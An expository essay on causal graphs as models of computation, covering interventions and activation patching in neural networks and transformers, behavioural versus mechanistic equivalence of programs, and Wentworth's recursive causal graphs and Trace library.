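# Causal graphs with repeated parts as models of computation in neural networks

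## Background: causal graphs, interventions and neural networks

A causal graph of a computation shows how the computation reaches its result. It has a node for each value that appears along the way, and an arrow from one node to another when the second value depends directly on the first. The graph contains more information than a table of inputs and outputs, because two procedures can give the same output for every input but take different steps. When a procedure repeats a step, the same small piece of graph recurs, so a short description can specify a very large or even infinite graph. Researchers draw causal graphs of ordinary programs and also propose them as descriptions of what a trained neural network does between its input and output, using the same few definitions for both.

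### Variables, mechanisms and solutions

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. A variable is anything that takes one value out of a range of possible values, such as a whole number, or true and false. Its mechanism is the function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Take four variables, with X as the input and these mechanisms for the rest:

- A = X + 2
- B = 3 × X
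- Y = A × B

The graph has four arrows, from X to A, from X to B, from A to Y and from B to Y. On the input 4, A is 6, B is 12 and Y is 72.

X is a parent of A, and A and B are the parents of Y. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give the usual test for an arrow. There is an arrow from one variable to another if, for some fixed values of all the other variables, changing the first changes what the second's mechanism returns. The mechanisms therefore determine the graph.

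That test requires an effect at only some setting of the other variables, so an experiment that finds no effect at one setting does not show that there is no arrow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has a four-node example in which A and B are both copies of an input X, which is 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if at least one of the copies is 1 and 0 otherwise. If X is 1 and someone forces A to 0, Y stays at 1 because B is still 1. A is still a parent of Y, because Y equals A when B is 0.

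A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a directed graph in which no path along the arrows leads back to where it started. A solution of a causal model assigns every variable a value that agrees with all the mechanisms, and a finite acyclic model has exactly one solution for each input. The solution can be found by computing parents before their children, so that each variable's value is determined by the input and the values already computed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe this as running the computation forward.

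A causal graph with cycles is not guaranteed to have exactly one solution. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two variables, where X is 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false. If Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5, there are two solutions, one with X = 6 and one with X = 0. If Y is true exactly when X is 5 or less, there are no solutions, because each value of Y leads to the opposite one.

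### Fixing a node and running again

An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism. In the commonest kind, a hard intervention, a constant takes the mechanism's place. The variable no longer listens to its parents, so the arrows into it disappear, while every other mechanism stays as it was. In the arithmetic example, fix A at 10 and keep the input at 4:

| Run | X | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
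| Input 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| Input 4, with A fixed at 10 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Input 8 | 8 | 10 | 24 | 240 |

In the second run, only Y changes in response to the new value of A, because X and B don't depend on A. In the third row, changing the input to 8 also makes A equal 10, but it changes B too, and Y differs from its value in the second run. No input produces both A = 10 and B = 12, since A = 10 requires X = 8 and B = 12 requires X = 4. Interventions can put a computation into states that no input produces, which is why they can distinguish procedures that give the same output for every input.

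Without intervention, A takes the value 10 on the input 8. An intervention that sets a variable to the value it takes in a run on another input is called an interchange intervention or, more often in work on neural networks, activation patching.

Hard interventions on different variables can be applied in any order, but if two target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one. A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with a new one, such as A = X + 5, so the variable still depends on its parents.

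The second row of the table also shows the answer to a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. On the input 4, if A had been 10, Y would have been 120. In medicine, answering such a question requires first working out the patient's unobserved circumstances. A deterministic computation has no unobserved circumstances once the input is known, so we can get the answer by running it again with A set to 10.

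In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish counterfactuals from the weaker claims that two quantities are associated and that changing one tends to change the other. They also warn that a counterfactual about one run does not generalise to other inputs unless a model of the mechanism supports it. In the arithmetic example, fixing A at 10 raises Y by 48 on input 4, leaves Y unchanged on inputs 0 and 8, and lowers Y by 60 on input 10. Someone who knows the mechanisms can work out the effect for every input X, which is 3X(8 − X), but the pair of runs on input 4 shows only that the effect there is 48.

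### Programs without loops

A deterministic program that contains no loops is already a causal graph. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, makes this precise by treating a program as a numbered list of variables. The first few are the inputs, and each later variable is computed from lower-numbered ones by an elementary operation such as addition or a logarithm. Every arrow in the graph therefore runs from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one, so the graph has no cycles.

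Software that computes derivatives depends on graphs like this. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) illustrates them with the formula ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂). The graph has two input nodes and five others, for the logarithm, the product, the sine, the sum and the difference. We can fix each of these five at a chosen value, as with A above.

Real code needs some changes before it can be drawn as a causal graph. Programmers often reuse a name, as in "a = x + 2" followed by "a = 3 × a". The name then covers two different values, so each assignment gets its own node. A conditional statement becomes a node that takes in the result of the test and the values from both branches, and passes one of those values on. The graph must include both branches because an intervention that flips the result of the test makes the answer come from the other branch. Automatic differentiation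 records only the branch that the program took, which is enough for computing a derivative on that run but not for interventions. Random draws count as inputs. A loop has to be unrolled first, so that each pass has its own set of nodes.

*On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) distinguishes intervening on a set of equations from intervening on a program. With equations, one changes the system and then looks for a solution, whereas with a program one interferes with the run itself. If there are no loops, the two procedures give the same numbers, because running the steps in order solves the equations.

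The code does not determine how finely to divide the computation into nodes. A node could be a single addition, a line of code or the output of a whole function, and each choice gives a different graph with different possible interventions. The same choice arises for neural networks, where it is much harder to make well.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a function built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed simple function to the total to get its activation. A common choice for this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs score well on examples. After that, the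 weights usually stay fixed, and running the network on an input takes one forward pass, which computes all the layers in order.

*Causal Abstraction* contains a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, both positive, and three hidden neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The output is half the sum of the three hidden activations. On the inputs 3 and 5, these are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. In general the output is the larger of the two inputs. If we fix h₂ at 0 and run the same inputs again, the output drops to 4, the average of the inputs. If we instead patch in 6, the value h₂ takes on the inputs 3 and 9, the output becomes 7. These interventions work the same way as those on A in the arithmetic example.

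In a causal model of a neural network, the activations are the variables and the weights are part of the mechanisms, so changing a weight changes a mechanism for every input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes a whole network in this form with one variable per layer: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). Once the input and the intervention are fixed, the network is deterministic. Setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention on one coordinate of a layer, and replacing a group of neurons with a simpler function is a soft intervention.

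### Transformers

Most of today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that suits causal analysis. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. An embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each position then has its own vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds to this vector, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. At the end, an unembedding converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

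Each layer has two halves. The second half, the MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), is a small ordinary network of the kind just described, and it works on each position separately. The first half is attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads side by side. For position i, a head computes

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

and adds W_O r_i to the residual stream there. In this formula x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices of learned weights. A_ij is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much position i takes from position j. In a language model of the usual type, j runs only over position i and the positions before it, and the numbers A_ij add up to 1.

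The head computes the A_ij afresh for every input, by comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from position j, so they are not weights in the sense of the previous section. They are variables in the graph, which can be read off and fixed like any others. On the definition of a parent given earlier, the arrow from position j is there for every input. It is an easy mistake to draw the arrow only when the head attends strongly to position j, as if the transformer's wiring changed from one sentence to the next.

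A forward pass of a transformer is a large grid of token positions and layers. If the nodes are the residual stream vectors after each layer, then each node's parents are the vectors one layer down, at its own position and all earlier ones. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives 96,000 such nodes, not counting the embeddings, each a vector with thousands of entries. The grid has no cycles because every arrow leads up a layer. Writing a long text takes many forward passes, since the model adds one token at a time and runs again on the longer sequence. Researchers can make the graph finer by splitting the nodes into the outputs of single attention heads or neurons.

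### Reading and overwriting every node

Anyone who has a network's weights can record all of these values, overwrite any of them, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. Few other complicated systems allow this. A neuroscientist records from only a small share of a brain's cells and cannot return the brain to an earlier state, and an economist cannot rerun last year with a different interest rate. Geiger and colleagues conclude in *Causal Abstraction* that claims about networks' inner structure can meet a very high standard of experimental testing. In practice, limited computing power and limited access restrict these experiments, since outsiders usually see only the outputs of a company's closed models.

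Full access to a neural network is not enough to understand it, though. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons reveals causal links to all the neurons downstream, which reproduces the network's architecture. The people who built the network already had that graph. It is exact, but far too large and uniform to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

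Interpretability research looks for accurate descriptions of neural networks that people can understand. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a much smaller causal graph from the network, with variables that stand for things a person can name. This is like recovering source code from a compiled program. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a graph counts as a faithful simplification of the network's full causal graph.

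## Two programs, one function: behavioural and mechanistic equivalence

To propose a small causal graph for a network is to claim how the network computes its output, as well as what the output is. We can see what the first claim adds by comparing short programs that sum the whole numbers from 1 to n.

A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with one output. For example, one function pairs 1 with 1, 2 with 3, 3 with 6, 4 with 10 and so on. An algorithm is a procedure for computing the output from the input, and a run is a single execution of that procedure on one input. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and an algorithm has a separate run for each input.

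One algorithm for the sum is a loop that starts from 0 and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. On the input 4, it computes the partial sums 1, 3, 6 and 10. Another algorithm is the formula n(n + 1)/2, which on 4 computes 5, then 20, then 10. If we overwrite the loop's third partial sum, 6, with 20, the last step still adds 4, and the output is 24. We can't do this experiment on the formula because it has no third partial sum. Its run does include the number 20, but as the value of a different variable, the product of 4 and 5, which the next step halves.

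### Agreement with and without interventions

Two more programs sharpen the comparison. The first is a loop that counts down, adding 4, 3, 2 and 1. The second also writes a list of partial sums, but it computes the kth sum as k(k + 1)/2, without using the sums it has already written.

| Program, on input 4 | Partial sums | Output | Output with the third sum fixed at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop counting up | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 10 | 24 |
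| Loop counting down | 4, 7, 9, 10 | 10 | 21 |
| Each sum from scratch | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Formula alone | none | 10 | no such variable |

All four programs are behaviourally equivalent, since they give the same output for every n as long as nobody interferes. They differ in the last column.

Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, give exact definitions for programs that fill in the values of a fixed list of variables. Each variable has its own square on a tape, and the program may not erase or rewrite a square. A solution is the complete list of values that the program writes. Programs T and T′ are equivalent if, for every computable intervention i and every assignment v of values to the variables,

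$$i(T) \models v \quad \text{exactly when} \quad i(T') \models v,$$

where the symbol ⊨ means "has the solution". They are weakly equivalent if this holds when i fixes nothing at all. The word "computable" makes a difference only when an intervention fixes infinitely many variables at once, because a program can simply store any finite list of values.

On the input 4, the loop counting up and the program that starts each sum from scratch are weakly equivalent but not equivalent. The loop counting down is not weakly equivalent to either, because the solution includes the intermediate values, and its first three intermediate values differ from theirs. Weak equivalence therefore differs slightly from behavioural equivalence, which ignores intermediate values but covers every input. If we treat a change of input as an intervention on the input variable, behavioural equivalence means the outputs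 agree under interventions on the input alone.

Fixing a variable at the value it already has changes nothing else in a set of equations, but it can change how a program behaves. The program might read a tape square before writing on it and act differently if the square already holds a value. Ibeling and Icard therefore exclude such programs when they compare programs with causal models.

### When the variables differ

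Both definitions assume that the two programs have the same variables, but the loop and the formula share only n and the output. If we compare them on those two variables alone, they agree under every intervention, and the stronger relation adds nothing to behavioural equivalence. If we require the formula to have a counterpart for each partial sum, we can't compare them at all. The definitions don't specify which approach to take. Adding the missing variables to the formula doesn't help, because there is more than one way to add them. One way gives the program that computes each sum from scratch, which is the formula with some idle variables attached and still doesn't match the loop.

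We need a translation between the two sets of variables, and between the interventions on them. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two circuits that take four bits. In the first circuit, B₁ is 1 if the first two bits are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. In the second circuit, D₁ is also 1 if the first two bits are equal, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output is a copy of D₂. The circuits look quite different under hard interventions. Fixing B₁ can flip the first circuit's output, while fixing D₁ never affects the second's, because no arrow leads out of D₁.

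But the second circuit contains all the information in the first, since we can recover B₂ by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. Under this translation, fixing B₂ at 1 corresponds to a soft intervention that makes D₂ copy D₁, and in both circuits the output then equals the first comparison. We can treat the circuits as one system described in two sets of variables if we allow soft interventions like this one, but not if we allow only hard interventions on D₁ and D₂.

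### A lookup table that converses

A lookup table is also an algorithm, but its answers are computed in advance. For sums up to n = 1,000,000, it would list a million answers, and running it would mean finding the right line. Changing one line of the table affects the answer for only one input, whereas making the loop add 2k instead of k changes every answer.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a vastly bigger table to argue that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block refines the test into a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so programmers could in principle write down a sensible reply to every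 possible opening remark, to everything the judge might type next, and so on for the whole hour. The machine would only have to follow the branch matching the judge's words. The programmers could even choose the replies that one particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. Block concludes that the machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it meets the definition.

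Block's objection to calling the table intelligent is that its processing is too simple. He would say the same of a table that arose by a cosmic accident, so his objection doesn't depend on the replies having come from other people. He also doesn't think that every difference in mechanism counts against intelligence. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. One can reject his judgement about what intelligence requires and still accept that the table and a person who reasons produce the same replies by different algorithms.

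The main reply to Block is that the table is too big to exist. By Block's own rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper that answers Block directly, "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". If that is right, a machine that passes a long enough test must do something other than look up whole conversations.

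Block answers that a definition of intelligence has to hold for every logically possible machine, however large. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to him that the definition should also require the machine to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block points out that this adds a condition on the internal process, and so gives up the idea that behaviour is enough. In practice, an observer can still use size to rule out a complete table, but this requires a fact about physical limits as well as the machine's behaviour, and it excludes only that one mechanism. Size doesn't help an observer choose between the loop and the formula, because both fit on a single line.

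### Marr's levels and strong equivalence

Scientists who study the mind and brain faced the same problem long before large neural networks existed. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), the vision researcher David Marr dealt with it by separating four levels of description: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms the algorithm is committed to, and the hardware. The problem being solved determines the computation, but the choice of algorithm also depends on the available mechanisms.

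Marr's book *Vision* (1982) reduces the levels to three, and the course page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describes his example of a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition, including the rule that the order of the numbers makes no difference. The algorithmic level is a method, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The implementation level is the wires and transistors. In the summation example, the function belongs to the computational level and the four programs to the algorithmic level. Whether someone runs the programs on a laptop or with pencil and paper belongs to the implementation level.

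The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted theories of the mind to identify the algorithms people use. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he calls a theory "weakly equivalent" to a person if it only reproduces the person's input-output behaviour, and "strongly equivalent" if it also gives the algorithm behind that behaviour. His weak equivalence is what we have been calling behavioural equivalence. It requires less agreement on internal values than Ibeling and Icard's weak equivalence.

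In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller explains that two procedures are strongly equivalent only if each intermediate state in one corresponds to exactly one in the other, and both move between corresponding states in the same way. He discusses two formulas that begin with the product (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5). One then adds n, and the other adds 2n − n. Both give 727 when n is 7, but only the second has to compute 14 along the way, so they are not strongly equivalent.

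This definition is looser than interventional equivalence if we apply it only to undisturbed runs. The loop counting up and the program that starts from scratch go through the same partial sums in the same order. We have to intervene to see that the loop uses its earlier sums and the other program doesn't.

Psychologists can rarely overwrite a person's intermediate states, so Pylyshyn looked for signs of the algorithm that are visible from outside. In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), he proposed comparing how the number of steps grows with the input. If each arithmetic operation counts as one step, the loop takes n additions and the formula takes three operations for any n. He treated matching growth as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. For example, the loops that count up and down both take n additions, although they are different algorithms.

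In a memory experiment that Sternberg published in 1966, response times helped distinguish two procedures that give the same answers. People memorised a short list of items, then saw a single item and had to say whether it was on the list. They could answer correctly by checking the items one at a time, whether they stopped at a match or always went through the whole list. If they stopped at a match, they would check about half the list on average when the item was there and all of it when it wasn't, so each extra item would slow the "no" answers about twice as much as the "yes" answers. Pylyshyn reports that each extra item slowed both by the same amount, which suggests that people searched the whole list every time.

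### Is a mechanism just behaviour at a finer grain?

Response times are behaviour too, which invites the objection that a mechanistic description is only a behavioural description at a finer grain. To describe a mechanism is to describe what its parts do, and a single step of the loop takes in two numbers and returns their sum, which is itself a pairing of inputs with outputs. We could also make the loop print every partial sum, and its intermediate values would then be outputs.

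Pylyshyn considers a related complaint, that psychologists have only behaviour to go on, so they can never choose between theories that predict the same behaviour. He replies that scientists in every field are in this position, and that they can still do better than weak equivalence because different kinds of behaviour are evidence of different things. This is a good defence of psychology's methods, but it doesn't explain how two behaviourally equivalent programs differ.

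A finer record of a program's behaviour is not enough to identify its mechanism, even though the objection is right that each part has its own input-output behaviour. If the loop counting up and the program that starts from scratch both print all their partial sums, the printouts match line for line for every n. They differ only if someone overwrites a sum and lets the run continue. A behavioural comparison misses this difference because it allows us to set only the inputs. A mechanistic comparison also allows us to set internal variables. These two sets of interventions give different equivalence relations, even if we call the results of internal interventions "behaviour" too.

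There can be more than two kinds of equivalence, because we can keep adding interventions. Two loops might agree whenever we overwrite a partial sum but differ when we overwrite a digit carried within one of the additions. They then run the same algorithm at the level of partial sums but not at the level of digits. So a claim that two systems run the same algorithm is incomplete unless we specify which variables and interventions it covers. Geiger and colleagues hold that computational explanations always involve such a choice, even if it is unstated.

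This matters for trained networks, which can also compute the same function in different ways. Hilary Putnam argued that with enough freedom in assigning computational states to physical ones, almost any object would count as running any program, so the choice of variables needs limits. Once we have fixed the variables and the interventions, however, we can test whether two systems agree. If we set the third partial sum to 20, the loop counting up returns 24, so a program that returns 10 under the same intervention works differently.

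## How recursion becomes a repeated part of a causal graph

A loop that sums the numbers from 1 to n performs n additions, so no single finite graph has the right number of nodes for every n. *A language for counterfactual generative models* likewise states that programs without loops are equivalent to finite causal graphs and can't handle an unlimited number of variables.

Every pass through the unrolled loop has the same mechanism, which adds the next number to the previous sum. We can therefore get around the limit by writing that mechanism once, saying how each pass connects to the next, and letting the graph be as long as necessary. In 2019 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, proposed describing every program this way. His example was a recursive function, which is a function that calls itself.

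### The graph of the factorial

The factorial of n is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the factorial of 0 is 1 by convention. Wentworth's program f returns 1 if n is 0, and otherwise returns n × f(n − 1). To draw its graph, we can number the calls from the outside in, so that call 1 is the original call, call 2 is the one it makes, and so on. Call k has four nodes:

- nₖ is the argument. In call 1 it is the input, and in every later call it is one less than the argument of the call before.
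- zₖ is true if nₖ is 0, and false otherwise.
- pₖ is the product nₖ × rₖ₊₁.
- rₖ is the result, which is 1 if zₖ is true and pₖ if zₖ is false.

Two arrows join each call to the next, one down from nₖ to nₖ₊₁ and one back up from rₖ₊₁ to pₖ. They don't create a cycle, because no argument depends on a result. Every call has the same wiring and, apart from the source of n₁, the same mechanisms. The four lines above therefore specify the whole infinite graph.

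Wentworth asks what f(5) would be if f(3) were 11. In a run on 5, call 3 has the argument 3, so we set its result, r₃, to 11 and recompute everything that depends on r₃.

| Call | Argument | Result | Result with r₃ fixed at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 120 | 220 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 44 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The answer is 220 instead of 120. Calls 4 to 6 return the same values as before, but those values no longer affect the output because the intervention removed the arrows into r₃.

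"If f(3) were 11" identifies a call by its argument, but the number of that call depends on the run's input. In a run on 6, it is call 4, and fixing its result at 11 gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 11 = 1,320. If we fixed r₃ at 11 again, we would change f(4) instead, and the output would be 6 × 5 × 11 = 330. To cover every input with one intervention, we can change the result's mechanism in all the calls so that it returns 11 whenever the argument is 3.

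### How a program can halt on an infinite graph

One reader objected that if the graph is infinite, the program never finishes. Wentworth replied that the output doesn't depend on the whole graph, and suggested imagining a lazy evaluator, which computes a value only when it needs that value for something else.

For f(3), the evaluator starts at r₁. It finds that z₁ is false, so it needs p₁, which depends on r₂. The same thing happens in calls 2 and 3. In call 4 the argument is 0, so z₄ is true and r₄ is 1, whatever p₄ is. The evaluator never computes p₄ or anything in call 5. Counting the input, it needs 15 of the graph's infinitely many values.

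The arrow from p₄ to r₄ is still part of the graph, because r₄ would equal p₄ if z₄ were false. If we intervene to fix z₄ at false, computing r₄ requires p₄, which requires r₅, and the arguments continue through −1 and −2 without reaching 0 again, so the evaluator runs forever on a program that halts without the intervention. Running the evaluator doesn't settle whether an infinite set of equations has exactly one solution.

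On the input −1, the program runs forever without any intervention. Wentworth considers it an advantage that his graphs can represent such runs, since some computations never halt and we can observe a processor in the middle of one. Suppose the recursive call is mistakenly written as f(n) instead of f(n − 1). Starting from −1, the correct program calls f on −1, −2, −3 and so on, while the faulty one calls f on −1 every time. Neither returns anything, so a table of inputs and outputs has the same blank entry for both, but their graphs have different values at the second call.

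### Trace

In early 2020 Wentworth turned the idea into a Python library, also named Trace. In the post *Trace*, he says he wanted a finite data structure that would give access to every value in a run of any program. He also wanted users to be able to override any of these values afterwards, without having chosen them in advance.

The usual way to store a causal graph is to give each node a unique name and list its parents. This is awkward for a graph with repeated parts and impossible for an infinite one. Even a small circuit can use the same name for two nodes. The post's first example, a ten-line circuit for adding three bits, uses C for both the incoming and outgoing carry, so the graph has a cycle if we read it literally.

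Trace allows the same name in different contexts. A context is a box of definitions, and n in one box is a different variable from n in another. A function call makes a new box by copying an existing one with a change. The recursive call in the factorial copies the box that contains it, replacing n with n − 1.

Wentworth noticed that calling a function is the same operation as an intervention, and Trace uses one operator for both. Suppose a box holds the earlier arithmetic example, in which X is the input and A = X + 2. Copying the box with X set to 8 calls the function on a new input, and copying it with A set to 10 is a hard intervention.

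Conditionals need something more, because the test determines which values the result depends on. *Trace README* (johnswentworth, 2020) writes the factorial's if-statement as a table with two entries. The entry for "true" is 1, and the entry for "false" is n times the result of the copied box. Trace first computes whether n is 0 and then looks up the matching entry. Both entries stay in the data structure, so someone who overrides the test can still follow the other branch. A run of factorial(3) goes like this:

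| Box | n | Is n = 0? | Entry looked up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | false | 3 × result of first copy | 6 |
| First copy | 2 | false | 2 × result of second copy | 2 |
| Second copy | 1 | false | 1 × result of third copy | 1 |
| Third copy | 0 | true | 1 | 1 |

The instruction to copy is inside the box, so every copy contains it too, and one box is enough to generate all the others. Trace evaluates lazily, so the whole structure takes up about as much memory as ordinary code. A program can retrieve the value of any variable in any box, the expression that produced it and the variables in that expression, and so work back from the 6 to the original 3. Wentworth warned that the tool was brand-new and unpleasant to use.

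### Changing one copy or all of them

At the end of *Trace*, Wentworth says he may adapt the notation to suit interventions on the trace rather than on the program. Editing the program changes every copy of a part, while editing the trace can change just one. In the factorial, each argument occurs only once per run, so "f(3)" can refer to only one call. In a recursive Fibonacci program, several calls can have the same argument, so "f(3)" can be ambiguous.

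The first two Fibonacci numbers are 1, and each later one is the sum of the two before it. A naive recursive program computes fib(5) by calling fib(4) and fib(3), and fib(4) also calls fib(3). Both calls to fib(3) return 2.

| Intervention | fib(4) | fib(5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| Set the fib(3) inside fib(4) to 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Set the other fib(3) to 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Set both to 10 | 11 | 21 |

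Programmers usually speed this up by storing each result the first time they need it. That version's graph has a single fib(3) node with arrows to fib(4) and fib(5). If we set it to 10, the output is 21, and no intervention on fib(3) alone can reproduce the case where one call returns 10 and the other returns 2. The two programs are behaviourally equivalent, but what fib(5) would be if fib(3) were 10 has a definite answer only in the version that stores results, because in the naive program we have to say which calls we mean.

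The difference between changing one call and changing all of them is much greater for larger inputs. To compute fib(30), which is 832,040, the naive program calls fib(3) 317,811 times. Raising the result of one of those calls from 2 to 10 adds 8 to the output, a change of about 0.001%. Raising all of them adds 2,542,488. An investigator who altered only one call might conclude that fib(3) hardly matters. In practice, a memory error might corrupt a single call, while a bug in the code for n = 3 would corrupt every one.

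Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, often merge duplicate computations. They work with dataflow graphs, which are causal graphs of stretches of code without loops. If two nodes are certain to have the same value, the compiler can replace them with one without changing the program's output. However, merging the nodes changes which interventions are possible, and a programmer who inspects the compiled program may find one variable where the source code has two.

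The mathematician Scott Garrabrant questions whether we should distinguish copies at all. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he argues that if X and X′ contain the same information, it makes no sense to ask which of them Y depends on. This holds for someone who can only watch the naive Fibonacci program, because its two calls to fib(3) always return the same value. But someone who can set the two values separately will find that fib(4) changes with only one of them.

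Garrabrant is interested in copies because an agent may be copied. Filan raises Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or that box and another containing $1,000. A predictor has already simulated the agent, and has put a lot of money in the closed box only if the simulated agent took that box alone. The decision procedure therefore runs twice, once in the simulation and once in the agent. If we change only the agent's choice, the contents of the closed box stay the same, and the agent gets an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. If we change both copies, the agent gets the large sum by taking the closed box alone. Garrabrant treats the choice as one variable that affects both the contents of the box and what the agent takes. A graph with two copies can represent both interventions, but it doesn't determine which one the agent should consider when deciding.

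### Counterfactuals, agents and physics

Wentworth's first reason for using these graphs is that they handle counterfactuals without extra machinery. The factorial of 3 is provably 6, so supposing that it is 11 contradicts arithmetic, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. On the graph, we suppose only that somebody overwrites one value during a run, which is consistent with arithmetic. This avoids the logical puzzle without solving it, and the answer depends on the program. A loop that computes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 from left to right has the intermediate values 20 and 60 but never computes the factorial of 3, so Wentworth's question has no answer there.

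His second reason concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. Wentworth's essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) gives the example of an agent that wants to know what would happen if it dropped an apple on a table, although it can see from its own program that it won't. If the agent has a causal model of the world, it can override the node for its own action and see what follows. But the model has to fit inside the agent, which is itself part of the world it models. A model can contain a copy of itself by using a pointer back to itself, which is also how Trace represents recursion. The agent would still need to recognise its own computations in the model, including any copies elsewhere. The essay leaves how to treat those copies to decision theory.

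The third reason is that Wentworth thinks the physical world is a graph of this kind. The same laws apply everywhere and at all times, so each small region at each moment is a copy of the same part. Programs run on physical machines, so the graph of a program would be a simplified description of some piece of this larger graph. The mechanisms repeat, but the values can differ between copies. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* says that symmetry probably won't give a perfect compressed description of New York's streets down to the last atom.

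Gács and Levin (1981) had already built a theory of computation on similar physical ideas in *Causal Nets*. Their theory starts from the history of a computation in space and time rather than from a machine that performs it. The nodes of a causal net are elementary events, and the arrows are causal relations between them. Gács and Levin express determinism as a condition on the graph's shape, which requires parts with the same structure to have consequences with the same structure. For any part A of the net, let A⁺ be A together with every node whose parents all lie in A. If parts A and B have the same structure, then any structure-preserving match between them must extend in exactly one way to a match between A⁺ and B⁺.

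In this theory, a program is a finite list of small patterns that specify how new nodes may attach to old ones. Given an input, it generates exactly one net. Gács and Levin show how this works for a Turing machine, a theoretical computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape. The head moves one cell at every step, so a given cell can change only at every other step. The state of cell k at time t + 1 depends on the state of the same cell at time t − 1 and the states of its two neighbours at time t, and this pattern repeats along the tape and through time.

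In a causal net, each node can have only finitely many ancestors, meaning nodes with a path of arrows leading to it. Wentworth's infinite factorial graph breaks this rule because every later call is an ancestor of r₁. A causal net for f(3) would be built up from the input and could stop after the base case. It would describe only that run, whereas Wentworth's graph covers every input.

Gács and Levin also found a limit on what identical parts can do together. For example, a fixed program running on a circle of n identical nodes cannot always determine whether n is even or odd. The program has no way to single one node out, so any merging has to divide the circle into groups of equal size. If n is prime, the only such group with more than one node is the whole circle. The program can combine only a limited number of nodes in one step, so it fails when n is a large prime. An ordinary program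 avoids this problem because its input has a marked starting point.

### The resistor and its power supply

One commenter on Wentworth's proposal doubted that cause and effect belong to physics, and gave the example of a 1,000-ohm resistor that has 1 volt across it and carries 1 milliampere. An engineer would say that the voltage causes the current if the power supply holds the voltage fixed, and that the current causes the voltage if the supply holds the current fixed, even though the resistor and the measurements are the same in both circuits.

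Wentworth replied that the circuits would respond differently to a change. If we swap in a 2,000-ohm resistor, the first supply keeps the voltage at 1 volt and the current falls to half a milliampere, while the second keeps the current the same and the voltage rises to 2 volts. The direction of the arrow is a fact about the whole circuit, including the supply, and we can test it. Wentworth conceded that people still choose which counterfactual questions to answer with a model, but held that some sets of questions are more natural than others because answering them takes less information.

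*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) describes the same reversal with a capacitor, where the current depends on how fast the voltage changes. The same equation holds whether the supply controls the voltage or the current, so the equation alone doesn't show the direction of causation.

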